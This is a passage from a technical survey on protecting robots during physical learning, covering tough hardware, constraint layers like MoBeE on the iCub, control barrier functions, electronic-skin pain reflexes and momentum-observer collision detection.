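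The researchers limited the pressure in each muscle so that, as a joint nears the end of its range, one muscle in its pair is stretched tight and stops the joint, even during very fast movements. The muscles also give way under an outside force, which absorbs some of the shock of an impact.

The arm started with a random policy and learned for 1.5 million steps on each of two tasks, returning a ball and smashing it. Each task took about 14 hours and more than 15,000 strokes. The reward had no penalty for speed or sudden changes, and for smashing it included a bonus for hitting the ball faster. Training ended because the policy had stopped improving, not because the hardware had failed.

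The real arm trained without real balls, swinging at recorded ball flights replayed in a simulator, which then calculated where each ball would have landed. In tests with real balls, the arm hit 96% of them and returned about three quarters to the other side of the table. When smashing, it raised the average ball speed from 5 to 12 metres per second but returned only 29% of the balls.

Büchler and colleagues think the same commands would probably damage a motor-driven arm of similar size, or at least wear it badly. They did not test this, but it seems likely because the policy often switched a muscle between its lowest and highest pressure within a single stroke.

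Softness makes the arm harder to control. The muscles respond differently as they warm up and wear, and the cables that connect them to the joints add a lot of friction. The researchers could not simulate the arm well enough to train it in simulation, so the real arm had to make every training stroke. They also acknowledge that it needed more practice than earlier table-tennis robots.

DEX-EE, a robot hand made by the British company Shadow Robot with Google DeepMind, is meant to be tough and precise. According to OODA Loop's *DeepMind is experimenting with a nearly indestructible robot hand*, it can withstand blows from pistons and a hammer, close in half a second and pinch with a force of 10 newtons. RoboticsTomorrow's *The most sensitive and durable robot hand yet created* (2025) reports that the hand completed a task even though the walls around it were so close that it hit them whenever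 it moved.

The hand has three fingers arranged like a gripper, whereas Shadow Robot's earlier hands looked more human, according to New Atlas' *Dexterous robot hand can take a beating in the name of AI research*. Shadow Robot's product page, *DEX-EE*, advertises long experiments without hardware failures, but neither source includes figures for how many hours the hand has run or how often it has broken. The evidence for the table-tennis arm is much better. Simulation is still useful even with a tough hand. Google DeepMind (2024) used DEX-EE to test a method for transferring skills from simulation, partly to reduce the cost and time of physical experiments.

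### Learning to walk on real robots

Other researchers have taught ordinary commercial robots to walk without simulation, by protecting the robot externally and limiting its movements. In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) trained a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with three motors per leg. It learned to walk in about 20 minutes, in four runs on flat ground and on a mattress, bark mulch, a lawn and a hiking trail. A simpler robot, the Minitaur, had taken one and a half to two hours in earlier experiments.

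On flat ground, the A1 wore a protective shell, and foam mats softened its falls. A separate policy, learned beforehand, stood it up again. The robot moved at random for only about the first minute. The researchers also kept each joint within about 11 or 23 degrees of its starting angle. In simulation, the robot made no progress without this limit, so the limit helped it learn as well as protecting it.

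Early trials on the real robot led to two more changes. The robot had been diving forward, because a quick fall onto its head counted as high forward speed. Measuring speed along the ground removed that incentive. Starting with the legs more bent also reduced failures. But according to the Open Ant's formula, the new posture puts about a fifth more torque on the knees, so the motors run hotter.

In *Gait in Eight*, Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues (2025) cut the training itself to about eight minutes for forward walking. Their robot, the 12 kg HoneyBadger, reached 0.85 metres per second in its best run, far faster than the Open Ant. Including falls, resets and safety stops, the runs took 17 to 40 minutes.

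The robot fell between 6 and 43 times per run, but the number of falls is a poor measure of success. In the run with six falls, the robot failed to learn to walk and simply stood. One of the safeguards also caused falls. In some runs, the learner adjusted a preset trotting rhythm. This method led to no falls in simulation but about 40 per run on the real robot, many of them because the legs kept triggering the safety stop near their joint limits.

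### The price of a tougher body

The Open Ant costs more than four times as much as the Lite. Its motors also make it heavier, which adds to the torque they have to produce, but their greater strength easily makes up for this. That would be harder on a larger robot. If every dimension doubles and the materials stay the same, the mass increases eightfold, while the torque at the knee and the energy of a fall both increase sixteenfold. Lupu and colleagues say that more complex robots could take substantially more effort to make safe for random exploration.

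Humanoids fall often while learning. In *STRIDE*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) taught two simulated humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, to walk from about 13 minutes of experience. Each fell about 440 times, or roughly once every two seconds of movement, nearly always before it could walk. Without the method's two main improvements, the average was more than 2,000 falls. One improvement made the joints hold their positions more stiffly. This made the effect of each action more predictable, but on a real robot it would probably also make the legs give less when they hit the ground. The researchers plan to try the method on real humanoids.

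The alternative is to learn the basic gait in simulation and let the real robot only refine it. Tirumala and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* because they consider learning from scratch on hardware likely to be highly unsafe and slow. The results from the A1 and the HoneyBadger suggest that this is too pessimistic for small four-legged robots, at least with padding and someone nearby, but the simulated falls support their view for humanoids.

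Starting from a working policy doesn't guarantee safe learning either. In more than 100 training runs on a four-legged robot, an arm and a small race car, As and colleagues found that continued learning could ruin the policy. The learner estimates how good each action is using what it learned in the simulator, and some of these estimates are too high for the real robot. The policy then favours the overrated actions, which lead to unfamiliar situations where the estimates are even worse. Updating the policy only once for every 20 updates to the estimates largely prevented this.

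In *SHOES*, Tsuruhara, Chen and Kawaharazuka (2026) avoid much of the problem by leaving the original policy unchanged. They put shoes on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, and trained only a small add-on that corrects the policy's output. The add-on does nothing at first, so the robot starts with its existing walk instead of random movements. In simulation with four unusual kinds of footwear, ten minutes' worth of training reduced the share of trials ending in a fall from 55% to 6%. On the real robot in flat shoes, the correction raised its backward speed from 0.10 to 0.25 metres per second, against a target of 0.30. But this only works if a simulator can first teach the robot to walk, and Büchler and colleagues could not rely on a simulator for their pneumatic arm.

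## A curious humanoid behind a constraint layer

The Open Ant and the table-tennis arm survived rough commands because their bodies were tough. The iCub humanoid is much easier to break. The cables that move its shoulders are too short for some combinations of shoulder angles. A program that ignores this limit, or lets the arm hit the body, will eventually snap a cable and disable the robot.

Researchers at IDSIA, an artificial intelligence institute in Lugano, Switzerland, wanted an iCub to explore by artificial curiosity for days at a time, without anyone checking its movements beforehand. They put a constraint layer between the learner and the motors, which is fast low-level software that keeps the robot away from joint limits and collisions, whatever the learner commands. Frank, Leitner and colleagues (2014) describe the experiments in *Curiosity driven reinforcement learning for motion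 planning on humanoids*. With the layer in place, the robot could explore for about two days, but the curiosity reward kept leading it back to movements that the layer had to block.

### From a reflex to a force field

The institute's first protective program, Virtual Skin, let the learner control the robot until a collision was close. It modelled the robot and its table with simple geometric shapes (129 for the iCub) and updated the model from the joint encoders. If two shapes that should stay apart touched, the program disconnected the learner, stopped the robot and moved it back through its most recent postures. Frank and colleagues recommend making the modelled obstacles larger than the real ones, so that a collision happens in the model first.

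They tested Virtual Skin with motor babbling on the real iCub, using all its upper-body joints except those in the hands. The trials totaled about two hours, with the joints moving at a fifth of their top speed. The random commands soon produced many movements that would have ended in destructive collisions, such as elbow against hip or hand against table, but the program stopped them all.

Its successor, MoBeE, began with the same reflex. Frank, Leitner and colleagues introduce it in *The Modular Behavioral Environment for Humanoids and other Robots (MoBeE)*. They picked 20 random postures and linked each to its ten nearest neighbours without checking whether the robot could move safely between them. The iCub then learned which links worked by trying them, which took about 90 minutes at a tenth of its top speed. The usual method is to check every link by computer in advance. For a map of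 5,000 postures, they estimated that this would take about ten minutes every time something in the workspace moved.

Frank's (2014) dissertation, *Learning To Reach and Reaching To Learn*, describes two weaknesses of the reflex. Noise in the encoder readings made the model flicker between touching and not touching. The robot also never retraced its path exactly, so if a hand had been moving along the table top, a small deviation on the way back could make it collide again. Under difficult conditions, the program could run out of safe postures to return to.

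### How the layer works

The second version of MoBeE has no separate reflex. It controls the robot all the time and repeats four steps:

1. The joint encoders report the angle of each joint, about 100 times a second.
2. The geometric model takes up the same posture. Around its solid shapes are larger ones that act as force fields.
3. Where two force fields overlap, the model computes a force that pushes the two parts away from each other. The deeper the overlap, the stronger the force. The model also computes forces that push joints away from their limits and the shoulder away from postures its cables cannot reach.
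4. The layer puts these forces into an equation of motion and sends the resulting movement to the motors.

The equation is

Mq″ + Cq′ + K(q − q*) = Σ fᵢ(t)

q is the list of joint angles, q′ their speeds and q″ their accelerations. M contains the masses, C the damping and K the spring stiffness, and the fᵢ are the forces from step 3. The equation describes an imaginary robot with springs that pull its joints towards a target posture, q*. The layer makes the real robot, which has no such springs, move in the same way.

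The learner can only set q*. If the way is clear, the forces are zero and the robot settles at the target. If the target is inside the table, the arm slows and stops where the springs' pull equals the push from the table's force field. Often the forces bend the arm's path around an obstacle.

The layer converts a push on the hand into a push on the joints using the Jacobian J, a matrix that relates small changes in the joint angles to the movement of the hand. It multiplies the force f by the transpose of J, which is much quicker than solving for the exact joint movement. The hand then moves in the direction JJᵀf, which can differ from the direction of f but never opposes it, because f · JJᵀf = |Jᵀf|², which cannot be negative.

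The forces also need the right proportions. A target far beyond a joint's limit would stretch the spring so much that it overpowered the repulsion. The dissertation therefore passes the spring force v through the function

L(v) = mv / (m/k + |v|)

which is close to kv when v is small and never exceeds m. The repulsion near a joint limit starts at a distance δ and grows steadily to a maximum at the limit itself. If m is half that maximum, for example, the spring cannot hold a joint closer to its limit than δ/2.

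### A reward for unexpected outcomes

The learner divides the arm's possible postures into a grid. Each action sets q* to a neighbouring grid posture. When the arm settles or a time limit passes, the learner records the closest grid posture. It uses these records to estimate the probability of each outcome.

The reward measures how much an attempt changes that estimate. If Tⱼ is the estimated probability of outcome j before the attempt and Pⱼ the estimate afterwards, the reward is

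R = Σ Pⱼ ln(Pⱼ / Tⱼ)

At the start, the software assumes that each action is equally likely to reach its target and to leave the arm where it was. The rewards then develop as follows:

| Where the arm ends up | First try | Second try | Third try |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the target | 0.0201 | 0.0095 | 0.0052 |
| In the same unexpected posture each time | 0.0487 | 0.0196 | 0.0103 |
| In a different unexpected posture each time | 0.0487 | 0.0345 | 0.0283 |

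All rewards shrink with practice, but rewards for unexpected outcomes start higher and stay higher. The learner plans ahead with a discount factor of 0.9, so it will move through several familiar postures to reach a rewarding action.

When an obstacle keeps the arm where it started, the learner earns the same reward as for reaching the target, because the software allowed for both outcomes from the beginning. An obstacle attracts the learner when it deflects the arm into a different posture from these two, or when its effect varies between attempts.

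### One arm and 4,000 movements

In the first experiment, the learner controlled three shoulder joints and the elbow of one arm, with nothing in reach except the robot's own body. Each joint had three positions, at 25%, 50% and 75% of its range, which gives 3⁴ = 81 grid postures. Each posture had 16 actions, so the learner had 1,296 actions to try. In the dissertation, Frank calls this number a mistake. Linking each posture only to its immediate neighbours would have given 432 actions and presumably shortened the experiment.

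Frank and colleagues compared curiosity with two simpler rules, one that picked actions at random and one that always picked the action the robot had tried least often from its current posture. Curiosity was the most efficient of the three, and with it the robot tried every action in about half the time it needed with the least-tried rule. The least-tried rule considers only the current posture, whereas the curious learner heads for parts of the grid where many actions are still untried.

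The experiment ran on the real iCub for about 12 hours and 4,000 movements. By the end, the curious learner had spread its attempts more evenly than either of the other rules, except for a handful of actions that it had tried far more often than the rest. These were the actions that ran into the cable limits in the shoulder. The constraint layer had deflected the arm to an unexpected position, and the resulting reward had led the learner to repeat them.

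This is the most important result for safety. Any thorough explorer will run into each limit at least once, but a curious one then returns to the limit because the outcome was unexpected. Frank and colleagues did not run the robot without the layer, but the formula suggests that curiosity would have sent the arm back to the postures most likely to break it. The formula contains no penalty for damage, and it rewards missed targets, which would be common for an arm with a snapped cable.

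The arm's irregular behaviour added to the attraction. Some blocked movements reached their target on one attempt and failed on the next, although nothing around the robot had changed. Frank suspects several causes, including sensor noise, leftover momentum and the coarse grid. An outcome that varies takes longer to learn, so the reward falls more slowly.

The strength of the attraction also depends on the software's initial estimate of how likely an action is to succeed. Frank repeated the experiment in simulation with the 432 actions. When the initial estimate was 60%, failures earned more reward than successes, and the learner clearly favoured three actions that the cable limits blocked. With the original 50%, these three barely stood out.

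Untried actions can also draw a robot to its limits. In a later experiment with 256 postures and 1,536 actions, the learner made 14,597 movements, about ten per action. It tried one action 228 times, although the arm reached the target posture only twice. The learner kept trying because that posture led to actions it had rarely or never tried, whose rewards were still high.

### Two days in front of a table

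For the second experiment, Frank and colleagues placed the iCub at a work table and let it move both arms and its torso. They report 12 joints, although the grids they describe cover 11, four in each arm and three in the torso. A single learner for 12 joints with three positions each would have had 531,441 postures to explore. At about ten seconds per movement, visiting each one once would have taken two months.

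They therefore used three separate learners. Each arm had the same grid as before, and the torso had 27 postures and 216 actions. No learner had information about the joints the others controlled. The experiment ran for 18,000 movements, a little over two days.

When the robot sat upright, its arms could reach every posture in their grids. When it leaned forward, some of the same arm movements ran into the table. An arm's learner could not distinguish the two situations, so the same action seemed to have several outcomes, and the reward fell slowly. The robot began to lean forward and lower its arms repeatedly. In between, it went back to exploring the limits of its arms.

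Frank and colleagues describe this as an interest in the table, which the robot touched frequently. The lowest postures brought a hand or elbow within 2 centimetres of the surface, and MoBeE's force fields were meant to push the hands away from it, so much of the touching may have been contact with the force field rather than the table. The way the researchers had divided up the body also contributed a lot to the attraction. If the arm learners had had access to the torso's angle, they could have predicted when the table would be in the way, and the reward would probably have faded sooner.

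Repeated collisions with the force fields taught the curious robot in which regions its movements often fail. Once exploration is over, an engineer can replace the curiosity reward with one for reaching a particular posture. The robot then uses the probabilities it has learned to plan a route, and it tends to avoid those regions.

### What the geometric model leaves out

MoBeE protects the robot only from what is in its model, so someone has to enter the table, or a vision program has to detect it and add it. In an earlier demonstration with the iCub, the program sent the hand straight through a ball's position while the ball was switched off in the collision model, but moved the hand around the ball as soon as it was switched on.

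The robot's own body can also be hard to model. If the iCub turns its forearm too far while its elbow is sharply bent, neighbouring body panels collide in a way that simple shapes do not capture well. Frank added a joint-angle rule to prevent this, but such a rule covers only collisions that are already known. The model also gets its posture from the encoders, so a shifted encoder puts the modelled arm in the wrong place.

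The layer calculates with positions, so it does not protect against heat or wear. Frank and colleagues do not report motor temperatures or signs of wear from the two-day run.

Momentum is another weakness. Frank writes that the first MoBeE was "never intended to be a foolproof safety mechanism", and it needed wide margins around obstacles and a slow-moving robot. The second version is more robust but still relies on the robot moving with limited energy. Justin, a humanoid at the German Aerospace Center, can apply brakes in situations such as when someone shoves its arm towards its body. The iCub had no brakes, so MoBeE could protect it from its own commands but not from a hard push.

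The layer also hinders learning, because the learner encounters only the combined limits of the robot and the layer, not the robot's true limits. If a force field is too thick, the learner records the postures behind it as unreachable, and the robot loses part of its range.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a more formal way to build a constraint layer. The engineer defines a function h(x) of the robot's state x that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary of safety. The layer then allows only commands that satisfy

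h′ ≥ −αh

where h′ is the rate at which h changes under the command and α is a positive constant. The closer the robot is to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach. At the boundary itself, h may not fall any further.

If the learner directly commands a joint's speed, and h is the joint's distance to its limit, the condition allows the joint to move towards the limit no faster than αh. With α at 2 per second, a joint 0.1 radians from its limit may approach it at up to 0.2 radians per second. At 0.01 radians, the maximum is 0.02 radians per second. A joint that always moves at the maximum speed gets ever closer to the limit but never reaches it.

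If the learner's command breaks the condition, the layer replaces it with the nearest command that satisfies the condition. All other commands go through unchanged. MoBeE's forces, by contrast, affect every movement inside a force field, including those that would have stopped in time.

A barrier function can also take momentum into account. If a joint is moving towards its limit at speed v and can brake at a rate a, it needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. The engineer can subtract this from the remaining distance when defining h. A joint moving at 1 radian per second that can brake at 5 radians per second squared must start braking at least 0.1 radians before the limit.

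If the robot starts in a safe state and every command satisfies the condition, it provably cannot cross the boundary. But this guarantee assumes that the model of the robot's motion is accurate, the layer reacts quickly enough and the motors can always deliver a safe command. With several barriers at once, there may be no command that satisfies them all. The guarantee also covers only dangers the engineer has written into h, so the robot can still hit an unmodelled table, as it can with MoBeE. Some methods learn the boundary from data instead.

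A barrier function would probably not make a curious robot less attracted to its limits. The arm would still stop short of where the learner sent it, and the reward formula would still reward the learner for investigating that. Telling the learner when the layer changes a command might help, because the learner could then learn to predict the interventions.

### Learning by touching its own body

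MoBeE treats all contact between the arm and the body as a mistake, but a robot can learn from touching itself. When a finger presses on a patch of artificial skin, the robot's sensors measure both its joint angles and the exact place of contact. The robot can use many such touches to learn where the parts of its body are.

Gama, Shcherban and colleagues (2020) simulated a Nao, a small humanoid, in *Active exploration for body model learning through self-touch on a humanoid robot*. The simulated robot had hundreds of touch sensors on its torso and head and a pen-like finger on its wrist. It had 1,000 attempts to learn how to reach any point on its skin with its right hand.

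Motor babbling worked badly, since most random arm postures touch nothing. With the finer of two simulated skins, the robot touched its torso so rarely in later tests that the researchers could not measure its accuracy at any point. Choosing spots on the skin as goals, as in Baranes and Oudeyer's method, worked much better. A version with artificial curiosity concentrated on areas where accuracy was changing fastest, and on the finer skin the robot's errors fell as it practised. The robot learned to reach its head better than its torso, presumably because it could also move its neck.

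The university in Prague where most of the team works has a real Nao with this kind of skin. In a follow-up study, *Goal-directed tactile exploration for body model learning through self-touch* (2021), Gama, Shcherban and colleagues explain that they stayed in simulation because long exploration would damage the robot. They also made the simulation faster and more stable by switching off collisions for every part of the arm except the finger, so their results give little indication of how often a real robot would hit itself with its elbow or forearm while learning.

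Some commanded postures would have put the arm inside the robot's own body. In those cases the finger hit the skin and slid along it as the arm kept pushing toward the commanded posture. The researchers discarded an attempt if any joint ended up more than 10% of its range away from its commanded angle. That keeps bad data out of the model, but on a real robot the motor would already have pressed the finger into the skin.

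They also tried a method that starts with the hand resting on the body and moves it in small steps. No joint moves by more than 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) at a time, and successive goals on the skin are at most a centimetre apart. This should strain the hardware less than jumping between distant postures, but the researchers ran it for 15,000 steps, and that much rubbing could wear out a real robot's skin.

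MoBeE would have prevented all of these touches, and the robot would have lost a kind of contact that Gama and colleagues consider especially well suited to calibration. If a finger landed 2 centimetres from where the encoders placed it, the robot would have evidence of the kind of error that MoBeE cannot detect. A layer could allow the fingertip to touch the skin while keeping the elbow and forearm away from the body. It would then need touch or force readings as well as joint angles, because the geometric model alone cannot distinguish a light touch from a hard one.

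## Artificial skin and joint sensors that trigger reflexes

A robot that learns through contact must distinguish harmless touches from harmful ones. A reflex does this with a threshold. When a sensor reading passes the threshold, the robot reacts in a fast, fixed way, whatever the learner has commanded. The iCub's Virtual Skin was also a reflex, but it reacted to collisions in a geometric model. A reflex that uses touch or torque readings also works with objects missing from the model. However, it starts only after contact, so it has to act before the force becomes damaging.

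### A skin that sends pulses

Gao, Zhang and colleagues at City University of Hong Kong describe an electronic skin for robots in *A neuromorphic robotic electronic skin with active pain and injury perception* (PNAS, December 2025). "Neuromorphic" means modelled on the nervous system, though the resemblance is loose, according to Slashdot's *Researchers Make 'Neuromorphic' Artificial Skin For Robots*.

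Many electronic skins transmit the pressure on every sensor at fixed intervals, even when nothing is touching them. In the Hong Kong skin, each sensor converts pressure into electrical pulses, with more pulses per second as the pressure rises. The shape, height and length of the pulses identify the sensor, so all the sensors can share one channel, according to *Biomimetic Tactile Systems of Electronic Skin*, a doctoral thesis from the same university. The thesis gives the skin's resolution as 10 millinewtons, about the weight of one gram. Sending pulses only when needed also saves power. BGR's *Can Robots Feel Pain?* reports that the skin uses about 2.5 milliwatts when idle and 5.6 under heavy contact, while existing skins use a constant 118 or so.

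A circuit in the skin adds up the pulses and sends a "pain" signal when the total passes a preset threshold. This signal goes straight to the motors, which move the limb away without waiting for the central computer. Because the pulses add up, moderate pressure can trigger the reflex if it lasts long enough. The circuit presumably discards old pulses, since otherwise even a light touch would eventually trigger the reflex.

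Suppose, for illustration, that the reflex triggers when the pulse count reaches 20, and that the count drains by 15 pulses a second. A light touch that produces 10 pulses a second never triggers it. At 20 pulses a second, the count grows by 5 a second and reaches the threshold after four seconds. With a hard press that produces 100 pulses a second, it gets there in about a quarter of a second.

The researchers covered a robot arm with the skin, and the arm moved away when the pressure on it became high enough to cause damage. They also connected the skin to a robotic face, which changed its expression with the pressure on the arm. According to TechSpot, they based the threshold on pressures that people find painful. That is a reasonable starting point for a demonstration, but a metal forearm can withstand far more pressure than a human one, and a thin plastic finger might break under less.

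The skin can also detect damage to itself. Each sensor regularly sends an "alive" pulse, even when nothing is touching it. If a cut disables a sensor, its pulses stop, and the missing barcode shows where the damage is. Magnets hold the segments in place, so someone can then pull out the damaged one, snap in a new one and update the record of which segment is where.

The Debrief's *Robots with Feelings* reports that alive pulses come 75 to 150 seconds apart. A robot could therefore keep working for up to two and a half minutes with no reflex in a cut patch of skin before it detected the damage. The Debrief also reports that the skin can misread several touches at once, perhaps because all the pulses share a channel.

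The skin senses only pressure, so it would not make an arm withdraw from a hot stove. *High-Reliability Thermoreceptors with Minimal Temporal and Spatial Variations Through Photo-Induced Patterning Thermoelectrics* describes a separate device that can. Heat on one end of the sensor generates a voltage, and when the voltage passes a threshold, an arm's motor starts a preset movement.

### How much time a local reflex saves

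The main argument for a local reflex is speed. People benefit from one because nerves carry signals slowly. Even the withdrawal reflex takes about 74 milliseconds to begin when the person does not expect the stimulus and 91 when they do, according to *Characteristics of the nociceptive withdrawal response elicited under aware and unaware conditions*.

A signal travels through the wires of a robot's arm in far less than a millisecond, and the controllers of many modern arms update their commands about 1,000 times a second. A local reflex therefore saves very little time if the skin is otherwise read by a fast low-level program. It saves much more if the readings would otherwise have to pass through a large neural network, or if thousands of sensors have to share one computer's processing time.

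The sensor itself can also be the slowest part. The Hong Kong thesis describes another soft skin, which measures both the strength and direction of a force but takes 127 milliseconds to respond, so saving a few milliseconds of computing would make little difference.

*Self healable neuromorphic memtransistor elements for decentralized sensory signal processing in robotics* argues that local processing also needs less wiring and tolerates faults better. A reflex in the skin could still protect the arm if the main computer crashed, as long as the motors had power.

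### Detecting a push without skin

A robot can also detect contact without any skin by comparing how a joint moves with how it should move. A momentum observer is a program that does this. For a single joint, the equation of motion is

I dω/dt = τₘ − G + τₑ

where I is the joint's inertia (its resistance to being sped up), ω its speed, τₘ the motor's torque, G the torque needed to hold the arm up against gravity, and τₑ the torque from any outside contact. The robot knows or can measure everything except τₑ and the acceleration dω/dt. It could calculate the acceleration from the joint encoder, but this greatly amplifies the noise in the readings.

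The observer avoids that by using the joint's momentum, p = Iω, which requires only the speed. Its output r, the estimate of the outside torque, is

r(t) = K [p(t) − p(0) − ∫₀ᵗ (τₘ − G + r) ds]

K is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. The integral of τₘ − G is the momentum the joint would have gained if nothing had touched it, so any difference from the actual gain must come from an outside torque. The r inside the integral subtracts what the observer has already accounted for. Without it, the output would keep growing during a steady push.

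Taking the rate of change of both sides, and using the equation of motion to replace dp/dt, gives

dr/dt = K(τₑ − r)

The output therefore moves toward the true torque and stops changing when the two are equal. It lags slightly because it closes the gap gradually. After a push that starts suddenly and then stays constant, the output closes 63% of the gap in 1/K seconds and 95% in 3/K seconds.

Suppose K is 50 per second and the reflex starts at 5 newton metres. Something then blocks the arm and applies a steady 10 newton metres to the joint. The output is 10(1 − e^(−50t)), which reaches 5 after about 14 milliseconds. Harder contacts trigger the reflex sooner:

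| Outside torque (newton metres) | Time until the output reaches 5 |
|---|---|
| 4 | never |
| 5.5 | 48 milliseconds |
| 10 | 14 milliseconds |
| 20 | 6 milliseconds |
| 50 | 2 milliseconds |

A larger K shortens the lag but makes the output noisier. If the inertia is 1 kilogram metre squared and the speed reading jumps by 0.01 radians per second, the output jumps by 0.5 newton metres when K is 50 and by 5 newton metres when K is 500. The larger jump is enough to trigger the reflex when nothing is touching the arm.

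On an arm with several joints, the same method gives one estimate per joint, although the equations must also account for how the joints affect each other. A contact on the forearm produces torque at the elbow and shoulder but not at the wrist, so the pattern shows roughly which part of the arm has hit something. The signs of the estimates show the direction of the push, so the robot can move away from it.

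Skin can detect some contacts that an observer misses. If a gap closes on the forearm from both sides, for example, the two forces can cancel and leave almost no torque at the joints, even as they crush the casing. But an observer works where there is no skin, so a robot that explores in tight spaces would benefit from both.

### Stopping, withdrawing and changing direction

Many robots respond to a collision by stopping until a person intervenes. In *Why robots need reflexes*, an interview from the Technical University of Munich, the roboticist Sami Haddadin points out that this would be disastrous for a robot touching a hot stove. Stopping would also be a bad response to a steady squeeze, because it wouldn't free the arm.

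Johannes Kuehn and Haddadin proposed an alternative in *An Artificial Robot Nervous System* (2016). Their software converts touch readings into a pain signal and classifies it as light, moderate or severe. The signal changes the arm's target posture, its stiffness and the torque of its motors, so stronger contact can trigger a stronger reaction. Haddadin says in the interview that their robot withdrew its arm when it touched hot or sharp objects. With graded reactions, a false alarm at the lowest level interrupts the robot only slightly.

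Withdrawing can cause a second collision, which was also a weakness of Virtual Skin. Kuehn and Haddadin later worked with Imperial College London on an experiment to study how people avoid this. Participants had to pull their hand away from a slap without hitting an obstacle behind their elbow. They withdrew differently depending on how much they expected the obstacle to hurt. They also threw the shoulder forward, which helped the hand move back faster. A robot could copy this by moving several joints together, but it would need to know what was behind it. A fall needs an even more flexible response, because the safest way to land depends on how the robot is falling.

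Sometimes the robot should stay in contact and use it to find a way forward. Kato, Balatti and colleagues (2022), in *A Self-Tuning Impedance-based Interaction Planner for Robotic Haptic Exploration*, had an arm push a peg through a rigid maze without a camera or a map. The planner estimates the contact force from torque sensors in the joints and uses two thresholds to choose a direction:

1. When the force reaches 5 newtons, the planner records the peg's position.
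2. When the force reaches 7 newtons, it records the position again.
3. The peg then continues in the direction from the first position to the second.

If the peg slipped 3 millimetres to the right and 4 millimetres forward between the two readings, it keeps moving in that direction. It can't move through the wall, so the slip shows which way is open. In a corner, the peg may not slip at all, so if it moves less than a millimetre in half a second, the planner "bounces" it in a new direction, calculated from the contact force and its recent motion. If the force exceeds 60 newtons, the planner abandons the attempt.

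Kato and colleagues tested this with three arm stiffness settings. The controller makes the arm behave as if a spring connected the peg to a moving target.

| Stiffness (newtons per metre) | Average contact force | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in every direction | 23 newtons | 31 seconds |
| 300 in every direction | 18 newtons | 36 seconds |
| 1,000 along the direction of travel, 300 across it | 11 newtons | 32 seconds |

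The average forces are all above both thresholds, so the thresholds steered the peg but did not cap the force. The soft arm pushed harder than one would expect of a soft arm because it reacted late. With a spring of 300 newtons per metre, the target has to get 23 millimetres ahead of a blocked peg before the force reaches 7 newtons, compared with 7 millimetres for the stiff arm. The soft arm's target got as far as 10 centimetres ahead, which would give a spring force of about 30 newtons.

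When the researchers added screws along the path, only the arm with mixed stiffness finished. The other two exceeded 60 newtons and had to stop. When a robot explores by touch, how its arm yields can matter as much as the force threshold for stopping.

### Where to set the threshold

The threshold for triggering a reflex has to be above the sensor's noise. Kato and colleagues set their thresholds fairly high for this reason and adjusted them by trial and error. The threshold also has to be above the forces the task requires. A robot can't learn to insert a plug, for example, if it pulls back as soon as the plug touches the socket.

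Some published pain thresholds would be too low for ordinary work. *A Bioinspired Perceptual Sensor for Spatiotemporal Decoding of Haptic and Pain Stimuli* describes a skin for artificial limbs with a pain threshold of 12.8 kilopascals, about the pressure of a 130-gram weight resting on one square centimetre. A hand could easily exceed that by gripping a full bottle. The threshold is the pressure at which the sensor's circuit begins to retain a brief memory of the press, so it doesn't indicate what pressure would break a limb.

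If the threshold is too high, the reflex may begin after the harm is done. But a lower threshold helps surprisingly little in a fast collision with something hard. If a mass m moving at speed v hits a surface that acts like a spring of stiffness k, the force peaks at

F = v√(mk)

after (π/2)√(m/k) seconds. Take an arm with an effective mass of 4 kilograms that hits a hard surface (k = 50,000 newtons per metre) at half a metre per second. The force peaks at about 224 newtons after 14 milliseconds. Suppose the reflex needs 10 milliseconds to start slowing the arm. With a threshold of 60 newtons, the force has reached 220 newtons by then. With a threshold of 10 newtons, it has still reached 205.

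Moving at half the speed would halve the peak force. Soft padding helps even more. With a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, the force would peak at only 45 newtons, after 70 milliseconds. A reflex with a threshold of 10 newtons would start slowing the arm when the force reached about 19 newtons, well before the peak. The padding would have to be more than 2 centimetres thick, though, which would make a fingertip clumsy. Researchers can also penalize impact forces during learning, so that the robot makes fewer hard contacts.

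A low threshold is much more useful against slow pushes, such as an arm gradually pressing into a table, because the reflex has time to act. Engineers can also vary the threshold across the body and adjust it as the robot moves. A fingertip meant to touch things can have a higher threshold than an elbow, and a slow, light part can have a higher one than a fast, heavy part.

*Bio‐Inspired Multi‐Mode Pain‐Perceptual System (MMPPS) with Noxious Stimuli Warning, Damage Localization* explains that an injury lowers the pressure at which the human nervous system responds. A robot could do the same around a cracked part. If one segment of the Hong Kong skin stopped sending alive pulses, for example, the robot could lower the thresholds of the neighbouring segments until someone replaced the failed one.

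### Damage that stays below the threshold

Reflexes do not prevent slow wear, such as the wear that repeated torque reversals cause in a gear like Leo's. Each reversal is far too weak to break a tooth, and a threshold low enough to react to every one would make walking impossible. A momentum observer with an accurate model would not register the reversals, because it subtracts the motor's own torque to find the outside torque. Pressure sensors on the robot's surface would not detect them either.

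A program could add up small loads over weeks with a formula like Meijdam's. But pulling the arm away would not help a worn gear. The robot would need to move more gently from then on, or someone would have to replace the gear.

An observer can sometimes provide indirect evidence of wear. If it estimates the motor's torque from the current, extra friction in a worn gear looks like a small outside torque that always opposes the motion. An engineer who saw this in a freely moving joint could check the gear. The friction also changes how much outside torque triggers the reflex. With 1 newton metre of extra friction and a threshold of 5 newton metres, a collision that opposes the motion triggers the reflex at 4 newton metres, while a push in the direction of motion has to reach 6.

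### Whether to call it pain

Haddadin says in the interview that artificial pain is "nothing more than a technical signal" from sensor data, and that robots are tools, not living creatures. He still uses the word "pain", as do many engineers who build these devices. The University of Glasgow's *E-skin that can feel pain could create new generation of touch-sensitive robots* quotes a researcher who calls the word shorthand for learning from an external stimulus.

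The best argument for the biological vocabulary is that it gives engineers design ideas. Human pain grows with the strength and duration of a stimulus, makes people protect an injured part and helps them avoid the next injury, all of which would be useful in a robot. Kuehn suggests that a robot able to anticipate pain could rank possible collisions by danger and plan around the worst ones. *Bio-Inspired Internal Representations of Tactile Sensation, Pain, and Damage for Artificial Skin* argues that robots living alongside people need mechanisms similar to human touch and pain.

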